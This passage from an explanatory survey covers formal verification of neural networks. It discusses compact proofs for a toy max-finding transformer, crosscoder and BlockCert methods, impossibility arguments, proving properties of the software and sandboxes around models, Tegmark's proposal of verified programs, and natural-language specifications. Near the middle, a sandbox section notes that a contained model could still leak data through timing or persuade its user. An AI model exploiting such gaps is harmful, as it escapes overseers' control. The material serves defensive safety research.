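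They chose a task with a complete specification: given four whole numbers from 0 to 63, return the largest. They trained 151 transformers, each with a single layer, which gave the right answer on 99.92% of inputs on average. The theorems have the form

average accuracy over all inputs ≥ b

and a better proof gives a higher b. Unlike local robustness, this covers every possible input, although it doesn't identify the inputs on which the model fails.

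The simplest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million. Gross and colleagues examined the weights to find shorter proofs. A transformer's attention mechanism sets how much each input number influences the result. In these models, attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in that number. If the inputs include 40 and 35, the 40 gets about 480 times as much attention as the 35. The model then copies whatever it attends to, so it usually returns the largest number.

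This understanding shortens the proof. Checking simpler inputs can show that the model is right on (12, 40, 7, 3) without running it on that input. The simpler inputs have the same largest and last numbers and only one other number from the original, such as (12, 40, 12, 3) and (7, 40, 7, 3). If the model gets them all right, it must also get the original right. The same checks cover many other inputs, so the total work falls by a factor of about four million.

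Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies in all. These are some of the results, averaged over the 151 models:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid even these checks, with a careful limit on the errors | 2 million | 70.2% |
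| The same, with a cruder limit | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Approximate one part of the model, with the crudest limits | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The models are equally accurate in every row, and only the quality of the proof changes. A short proof has to assume the worst about anything it leaves unexplained. If ten layers each add an error of at most 0.1, and each layer can double the error it receives, the worst case after ten layers is

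0.1 · (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512) = 102.3

In practice the errors may largely cancel out, but a proof can use this only if it shows why they must. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason, and identify this as a key obstacle to compact proofs.

Another obstacle is that the computation needed for the second proof in the table grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. The cube is 262,144 for 64 tokens and 125 trillion for a vocabulary of 50,000, even if the model still has only one layer. Language models also have no specification comparable to "return the largest number". The method could in principle bound how well a model predicts the next word, but a model that predicts text well can still give harmful advice.

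### Larger models

Gross and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) attempts a general method and tests it on a model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories. The method uses a crosscoder, a second network trained to represent the model's internal values in all layers as combinations of "features". A proof can then proceed layer by layer in terms of these features.

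This works best when each feature acts independently. At a typical node in the story model, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total, and the proof has to treat the rest as possible error. The researchers trained new crosscoders with a penalty for mixing features, which raised the share to 80%. They obtained meaningful bounds within a single layer of the type they studied, but the bound for the whole model ruled nothing out.

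*BlockCert* (2025) scales to TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, by proving less. It replaces parts of the model with extracted versions and measures how far each differs from the original. A theorem checked in Lean then bounds the total difference by a sum like the one above, in which each layer's error is multiplied by how much all the later layers can enlarge it. But the errors are measured on sample inputs, and the limits on enlargement are partly assumed, so the paper claims no guarantee for all inputs.

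Statements about a small part of a model are easier to prove. In earlier research on GPT-2, two of the first layer's attention heads (the units that carry out attention) appeared to detect repeated names in a sentence. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether each head keeps attending to the same word when the numbers that represent the sentence change slightly. The method relies on attention weights adding up to 1. For example, if the first weight is at least 0.5 and the third at least 0.15, the second can't exceed 0.35, so the first must be the largest.

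Zhang and colleagues proved that, for the smallest change they tried, one head was stable on all 60 test sentences and the other on only one. This difference had not been apparent when researchers examined single sentences, where the two heads looked similar. But by the paper's calibration, even changes two to four times as large cover only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different word. The proofs therefore cover small changes to the numbers that represent the original sentence, but no other sentence that a user could type. For deeper layers, the paper relies on a sampled estimate of the error with a safety factor, so those results are not strictly proofs.

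### Two impossibility arguments

Two papers from 2026 argue that such proofs face limits no engineering can remove. Ayushi Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, considers a procedure that examines any AI system and declares it aligned or not. According to the paper, no procedure can have all of these properties:

- Soundness: it never approves a misaligned system.
- Completeness: it approves every aligned system.
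- Tractability: its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the system.

Part of the argument rests on known results about computation. Verifying neural networks built from max(0, z), or ReLU, is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, which most experts doubt, some networks will take impractically long to verify. Rice's theorem rules out a general verification procedure for systems that can run any program. Agarwal notes that deployed language models don't strictly belong to this class, because their context and numerical precision are limited.

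The Reluplex paper proves that verifying these networks is NP-complete, then verifies several properties of the ACAS Xu networks. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, so the proof rules out a fast method that always works, but a particular network may still be easy to verify.

The other part of the argument is that testing a model on finitely many inputs may not show whether it is aligned. Suppose a model returns 1 if its input x, a number between 0 and 1, is greater than a weight θ, and returns 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it returns 1 for at least 95% of inputs, so θ must be at most 0.05. A model with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but they differ only on inputs between those two values. A verifier that tests finitely many inputs may test none in that range, and would then have to reject both models to avoid accepting the misaligned one.

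This argument is correct for a verifier that can only run the model. But a verifier that reads the weights can find that θ is 0.04 and approve the model immediately. The network verifiers used in the ACAS Xu proofs and the annual competition all read the weights, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

Reading the weights can prove a network correct on infinitely many inputs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write networks, including one that finds the shortest route on a map. For every place, this network stores a closeness c, which is 4,096 minus the shortest distance found so far. In each round, it should replace c with the larger of c and m, where m is the largest value obtained by subtracting a road's length from the closeness of the neighbour it leads to. The researchers checked this rule for every whole number c from 0 to 4,096 and every m from −5 to 4,096. If the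 distances are right after one round, the rule makes them right after the next, so by induction the network is correct on maps of any size. The proof took two seconds. It assumes that road lengths are from 1 to 5 and that the network runs for enough rounds, and it covers distances of up to 4,096. On a chain of roads of length 5, the network first fails at the 820th road, as predicted.

That network was easy to verify because its weights follow a simple design. A language model's weights come from training and follow no such design, so the example refutes the general argument but does not make language models easier to verify.

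Agarwal also offers an experiment as confirmation. A fast but imprecise method could verify a small network on 49% of a square region of inputs but was inconclusive on the whole square. This shows a weakness of that method, since a slower verifier could divide the square into smaller cases. The property may also have been false in parts of the square, because the network was only 95% accurate.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, uses a different argument. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a piece of data x is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print them, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity. Here x records one use of an AI system: the input, the output and the policy that the output should obey. The theorem states that for any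 sound proof system and any sufficiently large n, no proof exists of the statement

x complies with the policy, and K(x) > n

If there were proofs that K(x) > n for arbitrarily large n, a short program could search through all possible proofs, stop at the first one of this form and print its x. That program would be a short description of x, which contradicts K(x) > n.

Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases of high complexity. This doesn't follow, because the theorem only rules out proving compliance and high complexity together. For example, the delivery van's speed must not exceed 50. If x contains a noisy camera image and the output "40", its complexity may be enormous, but a program can confirm compliance with one comparison. Hasan sensibly recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output. But a fixed checker would have to accept those proofs,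 so the conclusion, if true, would limit this approach too.

Neither paper rules out verifying one system on a restricted set of inputs. Both assume a formal definition of aligned or compliant behaviour. Nobody has written one for a general-purpose language model, so developers face that problem before either theorem becomes relevant.

### Verifying the software around the model

Some formal-methods researchers regard compact proofs as a negative result, since the cost was high even for a toy task, and have stopped trying to verify learned components. They would rather verify the ordinary software that a powerful model might attack or depend on, such as encryption libraries, login services and the sandbox in which an agent runs its programs. A specification for a sandbox could be

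for all programs p inside: p sends data only to approved addresses

The specification applies whatever model is involved, but it doesn't limit what the model sends to an approved address or persuades its user to do. A program could also leak information in a way the specification doesn't describe, for example through the timing of its calculations.

Proofs about real software used to take experts years, which made this plan look unrealistic. Language models have since greatly reduced the effort. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs are about the compiled code that the computer runs, so a faulty compiler cannot invalidate them. They total 180 million lines, an average of almost 1.5 million per library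 (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

A small program can check proofs of that length, so nobody has to read them. People still have to judge whether the properties are the right ones. Ammann expects this to become the main human task as AI systems produce more proofs. ARIA's programme includes tools that look for hidden assumptions and edge cases in specifications.

### Verified programs in place of the model

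*Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) proposes deploying programs written by the most powerful models instead of the models themselves. People would write a formal specification, and the model would write a program and a proof that the program meets it. Tegmark argues that if a brilliant researcher invented a new algorithm for flying a rocket to a space station, we would ask for the algorithm as code rather than put the researcher in the cockpit.

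In his group's tests, models produced a verified program for 82% of specifications in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Their success rate at proving existing programs correct rose from 68% to 96% within a year. These figures date from November 2025, and Claude's work on the 123 libraries suggests that models have improved a great deal since.

A success rate of 27% is also less worrying here than it would be for a classifier, whose errors are not automatically detected. When a model fails, the checker rejects the proof and no program goes into use, so the engineer can try again.

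How much of a model's work this method could replace depends on which tasks have formal specifications. Tegmark's group is verifying the messaging app Signal, whose encryption is precisely defined. Tegmark conjectures that as models become more intelligent, they will be able to turn a growing share of what they know into programs. Even if he is right, the method cannot produce a verified program for recognising pedestrians or advising a grieving user, because those tasks have no formal specification.

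### Specifications in ordinary language

Developers of general-purpose models describe the behaviour they want in words, as OpenAI does in its public Model Spec. Despite its name, the Model Spec is not a formal specification, because a person or another language model has to judge whether an answer complies.

Rules written in ordinary language can cover far more than any formula in use today. A rule against helping people build weapons applies to requests in every language and to weapons that nobody thought to list. But developers can only use examples to test whether a model follows such a rule. Agarwal cites OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce forbidden content. That figure was accurate for OpenAI's internal test set, but it gave no upper bound on how often GPT-4 would produce such content in response to other requests.

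Engineers can sometimes turn part of a rule into a formula. For example, if a model must not reveal a company's confidential instructions, a formal rule could forbid any answer that contains 20 consecutive tokens from them, and a program could enforce this on every answer. The rule would still allow a French translation of the instructions, and it would block an answer that quotes a standard legal notice if the instructions included the same notice.
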